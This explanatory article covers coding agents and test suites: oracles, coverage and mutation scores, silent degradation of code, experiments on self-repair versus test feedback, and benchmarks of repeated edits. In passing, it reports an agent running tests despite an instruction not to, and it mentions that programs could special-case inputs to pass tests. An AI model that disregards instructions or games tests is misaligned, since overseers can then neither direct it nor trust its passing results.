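# Tests as ground truth for coding agents: silent degradation and how test suites should constrain edits

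## What does it mean for code to degrade silently, and for a test suite to be authoritative?

Coding agents are language models that write and change software by repeatedly editing files, running commands and reading the output. Programmers use them to fix bugs, add features and tidy old code, often with nobody watching each step. The main check on this work is usually a set of tests, which are small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and verify the results. Does code get worse unnoticed where those tests are missing or weak? Where the tests are good, how far should they limit what an agent may change? Discussing these questions requires some terms, most of which are decades older than coding agents.

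### How a coding agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's agent, Codex. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model either writes a final message or requests a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

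Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical case in which the company's agent is asked to fix failing tests. Claude Code might run the suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the suite again.

The agent's loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the result is right. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of Claude Code, says that the agent stops once the work looks finished, and that looking finished is the only signal it has if there is no check to run.

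### Tests and oracles

Take a function that divides a restaurant bill. `split_bill(total_cents, people)` must return one share per person, in whole cents. The shares must add up to the total, and no two may differ by more than one cent. This version does it:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    share, left_over = divmod(total_cents, people)
    return [share + 1] * left_over + [share] * (people - left_over)
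```

`divmod` returns the whole-number quotient and the remainder. For 100 cents and three people they are 33 and 1, so one person pays 34 cents and the other two pay 33. The project has two tests:

```python
def test_four_people():
    assert split_bill(100, 4) == [25, 25, 25, 25]

def test_three_people():
    assert split_bill(90, 3) == [30, 30, 30]
```

A test calls a function and then makes an assertion, a condition that must hold or the test fails. A test suite is a collection of tests. Suites can be large. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses 165 open-source applications to measure how well agents write tests, and the median reference suite for these applications has 679 tests, while the largest has 13,298. Many projects also use continuous integration (CI), a service that runs the suite on every proposed change (a "pull request" on GitHub) and can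 block the change while any test fails.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) breaks a test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which determines whether the output is right. In the first test above, the oracle is the comparison with four shares of 25. A test without an oracle can still run, but it calls the function and doesn't check the output. It passes unless the program crashes, so CI can show green even if the output is wrong.

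Agents write many tests of roughly this sort. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) classified 86,156 test-file changes by the assertions they added. The changes came from five agents active between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these changes, 80.2% added no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that some value exists. This figure probably overstates the problem, since an old test file may already have had other assertions before the change. Among new files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

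The correct output of a payroll run or an optimising compiler is hard to determine, and testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues that later work builds on, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. Barr and colleagues define "ground truth" as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and concede that it is unattainable except in trivial cases. When no automatic oracle is available, a person with some idea of what the software is for has to judge the output.

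A test's verdict depends on a source outside the test. Mughal and Bilal list seven such sources: a written specification, a separate implementation, an earlier version of the program, the current code, a person's criteria, obvious signs of failure such as a crash, and a language model's own knowledge. Two identical assertions can rely on different sources. If a programmer works out `[25, 25, 25, 25]` from the requirement, the assertion tests the function against the requirement. If the programmer instead runs the function and pastes in the result, the assertion only records what the code does now. The pasted test will flag later changes, but any bug already in the code has become part of the expected answer.

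People can also disagree about the right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) acknowledges that engineers and users may each have their own oracle, but assumes they agree so that it can proceed with its definitions. A working project has to reach that agreement before its test suite can be authoritative.

### Coverage and mutation score

Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the alternative paths at each decision point. The two tests of `split_bill` run every line, and the function has no decision points, so coverage is complete by both measures even though neither test splits a bill that leaves a cent over.

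Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, describe two ways bad code can get past a test suite. Either no test runs a given path, which coverage analysis shows easily, or tests run the code but miss an edge case, which coverage analysis does little or nothing to reveal. They recommend mutation testing as the better check.

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, and introduces one small fault into each, such as changing a plus sign to a minus or deleting a statement. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that at least one test kills. If a mutant changes `share + 1` to `share - 1` in `split_bill`, both tests still pass, because they split the bill evenly and the function makes no shares of that size. The surviving mutant shows that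 neither test covers a bill with a remainder.

Coverage and mutation score can rank two projects in opposite orders. Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the code that verifies transactions in two cryptocurrency projects:

| | Statement coverage | Mutation score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Core | 98.7% | 75.85% | about +23 points |
| Algorand | 90% | 99.7% | about −10 points |

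Researchers call the difference between coverage and mutation score the oracle gap. A large positive gap suggests that tests run the code without checking much of what it does. To check this, they read 26 Java files with coverage above 80% and mutation scores below 20%. At least 12 had tests that were missing several assertions, and another 7 had tests that lacked one particular kind of assertion. The remaining 7 were false alarms, caused for example by mutants that only changed a log message.

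A high mutation score doesn't show that a test suite's expected answers are right. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) compared coverage and mutation scores with the detection of real bugs in Java projects, using more than 100,000 tests written by 11 models. When the models worked from correct code and the tests were meant to catch later breakage, the mutation score and some coverage measures helped distinguish models that wrote strong tests from models that wrote weak ones. When the code might already contain the bug, coverage was not reliable, and mutation testing did not apply because it starts from a suite that passes, which excludes the tests that expose the bug.

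### Silent degradation

Now suppose someone asks an agent to simplify `split_bill`, and it produces this:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    return [total_cents // people] * people
```

The `//` operator does whole-number division, which drops any remainder. The code is shorter, both tests pass and every line runs, but `split_bill(100, 3)` now returns 33, 33, 33, which is one cent short. The shortfall always equals the remainder, so it is two cents when three people split 101 cents and can reach nine cents when ten people split a bill. Mutation testing could have exposed the gap in the test suite before the edit. It is less able to do so afterwards, because the function no longer contains any code for left-over cents that a tool could break.

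Let T be the test suite, A(T) the set of programs that pass it, and S the set of programs that meet the real requirement. The careful version of `split_bill` is in both A(T) and S, but the simplified version is only in A(T). An edit silently degrades a program when it moves the program out of S but leaves it in A(T).

Egashira and colleagues take a similar view. They distinguish the set of implementations that pass a test suite from the set that satisfy the specification, and much of the work on their benchmark went into making the two sets match.

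Programs in the gap are fairly easy to make, even in well-known projects. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries. They kept a fault only if the project's own test suite missed it and a model could write a test that detected it. Every program with one of these faults is therefore in A(T) but outside S. How often agents produce such programs unprompted is a separate empirical question.

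Real software almost never belongs to S, because it has bugs even before an agent edits it. The definition therefore has to apply to one requirement at a time. An edit degrades the code silently if it breaks something that used to work, which programmers call a regression, and no test fails. Whether a degradation is silent also depends on the test suite. If the suite also tested that three shares of 100 cents sum to 100, the same edit would fail that test.

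Correct programs can also fall outside A(T). The requirement doesn't specify who pays the extra cent, so a test that compares the output with 34, 33, 33 in that order would reject a correct program that returns 33, 33, 34. The problem is worse if someone generates a new test from the simplified code and records 33, 33, 33 as the expected answer. Charoosaei and colleagues call this a fault-enforcing test, one that passes on the faulty program and fails once somebody repairs it.

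Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. A whole suite is therefore sound if A(T) lies inside S, and complete if S lies inside A(T). The two tests of `split_bill` are complete if the requirement leaves only the order of the shares open, because equal shares look the same in any order. The tests are far from sound, because a program that returned the right shares for those two bills and wrong shares for every other bill would pass.

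The owners of a program need to be able to change it, as well as get correct output from it. *Does Code Decay?*, by Eick, Graves and colleagues, uses the term "code decay" to describe how large software becomes harder to change as it ages. *Predicting fault incidence using software change history*, by Graves, Karr and colleagues (1998), counts code as decayed if its structure makes it "unnecessarily difficult to understand or change". An agent could instead have done this to `split_bill` by writing one branch for two people, another for three, and a pasted copy for larger groups. Every branch would be correct, but anyone who later added a tip to the bill would have to edit all of them.

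If S describes only behaviour, that program never leaves S. If S also includes the owners' need for code they can change with reasonable effort, the program does leave S, but no behavioural test will detect it, because two programs that behave identically always get the same test results.

Tools other than tests can detect structural decay. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend their own programs over many rounds, measures structural erosion and verbosity separately from correctness. Structural erosion is the concentration of branching logic in functions that are already complex. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 rules for wasteful patterns. A better test would have caught the lost cent, but catching the pasted branches requires a metric like these or a reviewer.

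### Two claims about agents and tests

People who favour tests for agents tend to believe that executable tests guide an agent better than its own reasoning about whether the code is right. Willison's *First run the tests* says that automated tests are no longer optional for anyone who works with coding agents, and that code nobody has run works only by luck. The belief that tests are the better guide is an empirical claim and could be false. For example, the tests of `split_bill` did not catch the missing cent in the simplified version, but an agent that reread the requirement and added up three 33s would have found it by reasoning alone.

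The other belief is that a test suite people trust should constrain the agent's edits. A suite is authoritative when the agent must pass it and may not change it on its own. Claude Code supports the first requirement with a Stop hook, a script that can run the tests and keep the agent from ending its turn until they pass, although the tool lets the turn end after eight blocks in a row. To meet the second requirement, a project needs a rule about who may edit the tests.

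A rule that restricts an agent from editing tests protects the suite from the agent, but it doesn't make the suite correct. Art & Logic's *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Human Experts* (2026) describes a system that pays people and has an end-to-end test suite. An agent wrote most of the code and was told never to modify the tests unless a person had first approved a written plan. The tests passed throughout, but someone using the system by hand found a bug involving money.

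The usefulness of a binding rule therefore depends on how closely A(T) matches S. When the two sets nearly coincide, the rule blocks most bad edits and few good ones. When A(T) is much larger than S, edits like the one that lost the cent still pass. If even one test enforces that fault, the rule also blocks any edit that restores the cent.

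## Do agents do better when they can run tests than when they check their own reasoning?

Rereading the requirement would have revealed the lost cent in `split_bill`, which the two tests miss. Either kind of check can fail, so the comparison depends on how often each does. In experiments since 2023, models do clearly better when they can run tests that somebody else wrote and that cover the task, but running tests adds little when an agent has to choose its own. Some of the benefit that researchers credited to test feedback came from letting the model try again.

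### Why a second look can repeat the first mistake

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of this research, distinguishes self-feedback, which a model gives on its own output, from external feedback, which comes from another model, a tool or a source of knowledge, so a failing test counts as external feedback.

Suppose an agent misreads a bill-splitting requirement and thinks the restaurant absorbs any left-over cents, so it writes code that drops them. The agent then approves the code on review because it matches the same misreading. A test that splits a 100-cent bill three ways and adds up the shares gets 99 instead of 100, whatever the agent believes.

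Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Interaction Scaling* that a model can't add information about the right answer by reviewing its own work, because it draws on the same weights and prompt as before. A test run can add information because its result depends on how the program behaves. They derive this from the data-processing inequality, but concede that the theorem limits information, not the quality of the code. A model can have a piece of information and fail to use it in its first draft. For example, an agent that overlooked a requirement in the prompt that shares add up to the total may need only a second reading to fix its code.

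An agent could also predict what its program would do on a test without running it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains models to predict the output of their own code on public tests and to use the prediction as feedback. The models still did worse with predicted results than with real ones.

### How much a check is worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of an agent's drafts are correct, and when the agent reviews them it accepts 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it would accept 570 correct and 240 wrong, so about 70% of the accepted drafts would be correct. A good test suite that passes 99% of the correct drafts and 10% of the wrong ones would accept 594 correct and 40 wrong, raising that share to about 94%.

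If p is the share of drafts that are correct, a the share of correct drafts that the check accepts, and b the share of wrong drafts that it accepts, then the share of accepted drafts that are correct is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

| Check | Correct drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Accepted drafts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Self-review | 95% | 60% | 70% |
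| Strong suite | 99% | 10% | 94% |
| Weak suite | 99% | 80% | 65% |

The result depends mostly on the ratio a/b, which is 1.6 for self-review, 9.9 for the strong suite and 1.2 for the weak one. Being executable doesn't make up for passing most wrong drafts, so in this example the agent would do better to trust its own review than the weak suite.

Better models don't remove the difference between self-review and testing. If 95% of drafts were correct to begin with, self-review would leave 3.2% of the accepted drafts wrong, and the strong test suite would leave 0.5%. The gap in percentage points is much smaller than before, but the suite still lets through only about a sixth as many errors.

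This calculation treats a check only as a filter. In practice, an agent also revises the drafts that fail, and the failure message may help it do so. Most of the disagreement between experiments is about how well checks guide these revisions.

### The experiments of 2023

Several groups had reported that language models improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated these experiments on school mathematics problems, multiple-choice common-sense questions and questions that require combining several facts. The model answered, then reviewed its answer and answered again up to twice.

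The earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, and GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Huang and colleagues took the correct answers away, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5's score then fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%.

The gains vanished because the stopping rule had protected every correct answer from revision, so the score could not fall. Without that protection, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The rule revealed even more on multiple-choice questions, because ruling out a wrong choice leaves one fewer option to consider. GPT-3.5's score on those questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the rule and fell to 41.8% without it.

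Huang and colleagues found two further reasons to distrust the earlier results. One was the number of responses. Three copies of a model that debated their answers reached 83.0% on the mathematics problems after nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The other was the wording of the prompts. On a writing task, an earlier group's review prompt had described the task more fully than its first prompt. When the first prompt contained the full description, a single attempt scored 81.8%, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%.

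None of these tasks involved code. For code, a test suite can replace the answer key as the signal for the model to stop. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, measured how much this helps. Their models wrote a program, received feedback and revised the program, sometimes after explaining the code or tracing it line by line. The feedback came either from running tests or from the model's own judgment of its code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the best feedback format in each case.

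| Task | Model | One attempt | Revision without running tests | Revision with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating C++ to Python | Codex (2021 model) | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| | GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Short Python problems | Codex (2021 model) | 61.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| | GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.4 | 80.6 |

Results were better with tests in every row, but the translation results overstate the benefit because each prompt contained all ten of the tests later used to score the translation. The prompts for the Python problems contained only one of the three tests, so those gains are better evidence that the programs improved.

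The same experiments give an early indication of how much detail a model needs from a test. On the Python problems, Codex's score rose from 61.4% to 68.2% when the feedback was only that its program was wrong, and details of the failure added another point or two. The details helped GPT-4 more on translation, where its score rose from 77.3% to 80.9% with only the verdict and to 88.8% with the test results as well.

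*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares repairing a failed program with writing a new one. Both approaches got the same number of programs and the full set of tests, so the study compared two ways of using the same suite. On a collection of interview and competition problems, GPT-4 did best when it wrote many different drafts and repaired each one once. Ten drafts with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as the same total number of programs written from scratch, while two drafts with ten repairs each succeeded only 0.97 times as often.

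A model may still be unable to work out why its code is wrong after a test has failed. Olausson and colleagues took 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong and asked 16 programmers to explain the mistakes. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time when they followed its own explanations and 52.6% when they followed the programmers'. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations plainly inaccurate, against 7 of the programmers' 80.

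### Better feedback or another attempt?

*Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (Pujar, Ceka and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research up to December 2025, found that methods that use the structure of code or feedback from running it often come with better results. This pattern doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the feedback and how much from trying again. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), warns that repeated sampling, formatting fixes and extra computation all inflate the gains in simple comparisons.

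*Feedback Over Form* (2026) makes a typical simple comparison. A model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, solved 46.7% of the problems in a standard Python benchmark in one attempt, and 57.3% after revising its programs using the results of running them. This is a real gain over stopping after one attempt, but some of it may come from the extra attempts rather than from those results.

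Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine to pull the two apart. Three small models attempted 378 Python problems, with up to eight retries after a failure. The retries came in four kinds:

- the original prompt again, with no mention of the failed attempt
- the failed program, with a notice that it was wrong and nothing else
- the failed program with the input that broke it, the expected output and the actual output
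- the same test output, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting

Starting over worked best for the two smallest models. The model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 74.9% this way and 68.8% with each of the other three methods. At 7 billion parameters the difference nearly disappeared, with 82.0% for starting over, 81.0% for test output, and 82.8% for test output plus a diagnosis, which used 2.5 times as many tokens. Test output did not do measurably better than the empty notice at any model size.

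Verma's explanation is that models anchor on the failed program. Models that saw it wrote a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Whether test feedback appears to help depends on the comparison. The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher with feedback than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts.

Tests were still useful to those models. Every retry loop in the experiment, including the one that started afresh each time, ended when a program passed. Verma's result counts against showing a small model its failed program, but it doesn't make the suite's pass or fail result any less useful.

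*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports a similar experiment on models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using only problems where eight earlier drafts had all failed. A solution counted only if it also passed tests that never appeared in the prompt, which guards against copying the expected answers. Across 290 model-problem pairs, models solved 26 when given the failed program and facts from running it, and 26 when they started fresh. They solved 15 fewer when generic filler replaced the facts alongside the same failed code, though that difference reversed in a small separate sample. İşcan interprets the facts as repairing the harm that the failed code does.

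Both experiments used models far weaker than those inside commercial coding agents, and Verma's data suggest that this matters. Across six configurations from two model families, seeing the failed program hurt performance less as the models' first attempts improved. The loss fell from 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20% of problems to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. A nearly correct draft is a good place to start. Six configurations are too few to extend the trend with confidence to much stronger models, but experiments on those models point the same way.

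### Stronger models and harder problems

In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with models that answer more directly. They gave four models 450 LeetCode programming problems in Python and Java, then allowed up to ten rounds of revision on each of the 32 problems that the models failed most often. After a wrong answer, the model saw the input, the expected output, its own output and all its earlier attempts.

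The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over the rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini levelled off after one or two. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 at the first attempt, and solved 68.8% within ten rounds in a run that the researchers used to choose settings. The kind of error made a large difference:

| Kind of error | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|
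| Code does not compile | none occurred | 88.2% |
| Crash while running | 82.8% | 23.6% |
| Wrong answer | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Too slow | 18.6% | 21.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 fixed 60.0% of wrong Python answers and o4-mini fixed 52.3%, while the other two models fixed 28.6% and 23.9%. This suggests that reasoning and testing complement each other, since the models that reason more also benefit more from a failed test.

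The size of the effect is less certain. Zhang and Kothari had no comparison group of fresh attempts, and they chose problems because models had failed them, so some improvement was likely on any second try. The expected outputs may also have given away part of the answer. An error counted as fixed if the next program passed more test cases, which could happen if the program merely special-cased the one input the model had just been shown.

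Li and Shi compared four ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to use the same fixed number of tokens per task on 15 hard coding tasks: longer reasoning, many independent drafts, and two kinds of loop that ran tests and revised. The success rate levelled off with longer reasoning and with independent drafts, the latter at 86.7% even though the real test suite was used to select the best draft. Both loops scored higher, and the one with separate writing and reviewing roles reached 100% in all three runs. GPT-5 and a large Qwen model also improved, by at least 20 points over a single attempt.

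This is the opposite of Verma's ranking, and the failed drafts help explain why. Sonnet 4's failed drafts usually worked except for an edge case, such as an off-by-one boundary. The failing test showed which input broke the code, and the model rewrote that part. A model that knows only that its draft failed has to find the faulty case itself.

These results call for caution because Li works for an AI company, Pine AI, and the set has only 15 tasks. More importantly, the same tests guided the revisions and produced the final score. The 100% shows that the loop can pass tests whose expected values the model has seen. Hidden tests would be needed to show whether the programs also work in other cases.

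### When agents choose their own tests

In ordinary work, a coding agent isn't given finished tests for the bug it has to fix, but it can run the project's existing suite and any scripts it writes itself. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that helps. Three agents attempted 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real bug report and checks its patch against an official set of tests. The agents worked once with no restrictions and once with an instruction not to run tests and without the project's dependencies installed. Three further conditions limited the number of test runs or asked the agent to consider their cost.

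| Agent and model | Task set | Solved without running tests | Solved with free use of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| | Verified | 13% | 14% |

For the two commercial agents, the average difference was 1.25 points, well within what chance could produce. Across all 600 pairs of attempts, running tests turned 29 failures into successes and 24 successes into failures. Without tests, Claude Code also used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing reasoning doing as well as testing.

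Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests despite being told not to, so Lin and colleagues repeated its Verified tasks with the test commands blocked. It solved 63% of them, compared with 67% when it was allowed to run tests. This difference could also be due to chance, but there were too few tasks to rule out a real benefit of several points. Only one of the six comparisons was precise enough to show that the two conditions were within five points of each other.

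The models may also have seen the published fixes in training and not needed to test anything. Codex wrote the same patch in both conditions only 1% of the time and Claude Code 24%, which is evidence against plain recitation but doesn't rule out a vaguer memory of the solution. The Qwen model predates one of the two task sets and showed the same pattern, but it solved so few tasks that a benefit from testing would have been hard to see.

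The failures better explain the small difference. When Claude Code failed a task in both conditions and had run tests after editing, its own tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases. For Codex, the figure was 100%. These rates are close to that of the weak suite in the invented example, which accepted 80% of wrong drafts and did worse than self-review. The comparison is rough, since a test that passed at some point may have failed later, but a check that nearly always passes gives an agent little information. Separate research also found that agents that wrote more tests did not solve more issues.

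The result is therefore little evidence about how agents do with strong test suites that people wrote beforehand, which agents have used to build some large programs. But it is evidence against the idea that being able to run code is enough by itself.

### A separate model as the checker

A second model can also judge the first one's work, an option between self-review and running a test suite. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that in Anthropic's internal tests a separate grader with written criteria raised success at generating structured files by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The 10-point gain is the best case, and the comparison was with a standard prompting loop, not executable tests. Anthropic also sells both the agent and the grading method.

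*Review Beats Planning* (2026) studies a setup in which a larger general model reviews code written by a smaller specialist model. Review added 9.8 points on a benchmark with detailed task descriptions and 2.3 points on one with brief descriptions. A reviewer, like a tester, apparently needs something to compare the code with. The result also agrees with the 2023 experiments on self-repair, in which weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model explained the failures.

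A grader can reveal answers too. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a teacher model comments on a student model's failed attempts and may have private information about the task. The teacher is told to diagnose the mistake without stating the solution. Any grader whose criteria come from a known solution needs a similar safeguard. Otherwise, the improvement may reflect how much of the solution the grader revealed.

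Li and Shi directly compared a model's criticism with test results, allowing one round of review each. Criticism plus a failing test solved slightly more of the coding tasks than criticism alone, but that gap comes from a single run with a smaller budget, so it means little. The difference in cost was clearer: the version with tests was about 2.5 times cheaper. Adding a linter, a tool that inspects code without running it, made no difference because the bugs appeared only when the program ran.

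Model graders have the same limit. When a model judged 15 complicated diagrams from screenshots, it rated 14 of them perfect. A program that measured the position of every element found that only 3 had no overlapping or cut-off text. When the model reviewed slides from screenshots, they ended up with more layout faults than they started with, while feedback from the measuring program removed 73% of the faults.

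## Does agent-written code get worse over successive edits, and would anyone notice?

Most of the experiments so far gave an agent one task and stopped when it finished. Software in use keeps changing, so an agent that maintains a program must build on its own earlier work, including any mistakes the checks missed. Several benchmarks from 2026 reproduce this by giving agents a series of requests on the same code. The code gets worse as the requests go on, and the agents seldom notice. Uncaught faults explain much of the decline in correctness. The structure of the code also deteriorates, but how much this affects later correctness is much less clear.

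### Extending a program without seeing the tests

*SlopCodeBench* has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a specification. At each later checkpoint, it extends its own program to meet a new specification, with no memory of the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. It then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, searches that match the structure of code, automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it later. The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal design. It never sees the tests or their results.

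None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test, old and new, at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the new tests at 55 checkpoints (28.1%), but at 26 of those it failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint. A developer who tried out only the latest feature would have missed those failures.

The gap doesn't show when the old behaviour went wrong. The agent may have misread the earlier specification and carried the fault forward, or broken working code while adding the new feature. The gap also overstates the number of separate mistakes, because one fault at the second of eight checkpoints can spoil the scores for checkpoints two through eight. The scores are also low partly because the tests are demanding. GPT 5.5 passed the core tests, which cover only what the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints.

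### Measuring the structure of the code

The benchmark's measure of structural erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is one plus the number of decision points in a function. Each function has a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

The erosion score is then:

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a restaurant program contains this function:

```python
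def tip(total_cents, service):
    if service == "good":
        return total_cents // 5
    elif service == "fair":
        return total_cents // 10
    else:
        return 0
```

It has two decision points and seven lines, so its CC is 3 and its mass is 3 × √7, or about 7.9. If every other function is simple too, erosion is 0. Suppose ten later requests each add a grade of service, and the agent handles each one with another `elif` and `return`. The function grows to 27 lines with a CC of 13 and a mass of 67.5. If the rest of the program has a mass of 30, erosion is 67.5 / 97.5, or 0.69. A version that looked up the rate in a table could give the same tips with no decision points.

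Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated, with lines that are both counted once. If 20 lines of a 100-line program match a rule for wasteful code, 15 are duplicates, and 5 are both, verbosity is 0.30.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a `main` function that grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, while its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. Much of the growth came from seven command-line options. The agent repeated the same pair of branches for each option instead of writing one shared helper.

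To see whether this is normal for software, the researchers took the same measurements from the histories of 473 open-source Python repositories:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Human code also tends to become more verbose, but verbosity grew about seven times as fast per step in the agents' programs, and erosion about five times as fast. The steps are not equivalent, though, because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a young program, while the human figures come from up to 30 commits sampled across the life of a maintained project.

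It is also unclear how much erosion matters. A program's erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). Eroded code may still be harder for people to read and change, but this benchmark provides little evidence that erosion itself makes an agent's next feature fail.

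Telling agents to write cleaner code helped at first. The abstract of *SlopCodeBench* reports a reduction of up to a third in initial erosion and verbosity, but the detailed results show a larger effect on erosion. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered average erosion by 34% for GPT 5.3 Codex, 45% for GPT 5.4 and 58% for GPT 5.5, and lowered verbosity by 28% to 36%. With the prompt, only GPT 5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The other models' code started out cleaner than it did without the prompt but still got worse. The prompt also reduced GPT 5.5's share of fully correct checkpoints from 14.8% to 9.2%.

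### Inherited faults or bad structure?

*SlopCodeBench* can't establish that missing tests cause the decline, because it has no comparison group of agents that could see the tests. Later checkpoints may also be harder, which could also explain the decline. The benchmark doesn't cover the newest models either. In October 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page still listed nothing newer than GPT 5.5. Snorkel AI helped fund the research. Other benchmarks have since tested newer models, and some separate the possible causes.

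Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests grade every request, but the agent never learns the result. Averaged over ten models, 51% of chains ended with a program that passed all its tests. The rate ranged from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. The agent completed every request immediately and never broke a passing test in only 39% of chains.

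Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon then varied the code that agents started from when given a request. When the agents' earlier code had passed all its hidden tests, they did nearly as well starting from it as from the human developers' code, with an average difference of one percentage point. If the earlier code contained an undetected failure, agents failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they attempted the same request from the developers' code.

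In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent benchmark in which agents extend a single feature over 2 to 10 stages, the new behaviour worked in 70.2% of stages after a success and only 22.6% after a failure. Some of that difference comes from agents failing twice at a hard feature. Because difficult requests tend to come together, the comparison has to use the same request. When the researchers compared agents at the same stage of the same task, the figures were 72.6% and 29.0%, so the gap hardly shrank, although the agents in each group may still have differed in ability.

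*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) found a similar pattern in much larger tasks, such as updating a Lua interpreter through successive versions of the language. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, and the agent has two to four hours for each step. Across nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps when they had passed the previous one and 14.1% when they had failed it. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 56.8% of its steps but completed only 18.5% of its tasks. The benchmark has no runs that start a later step from a correct program, so it can't separate failures caused by inherited faults from failures caused by the difficulty of the steps.

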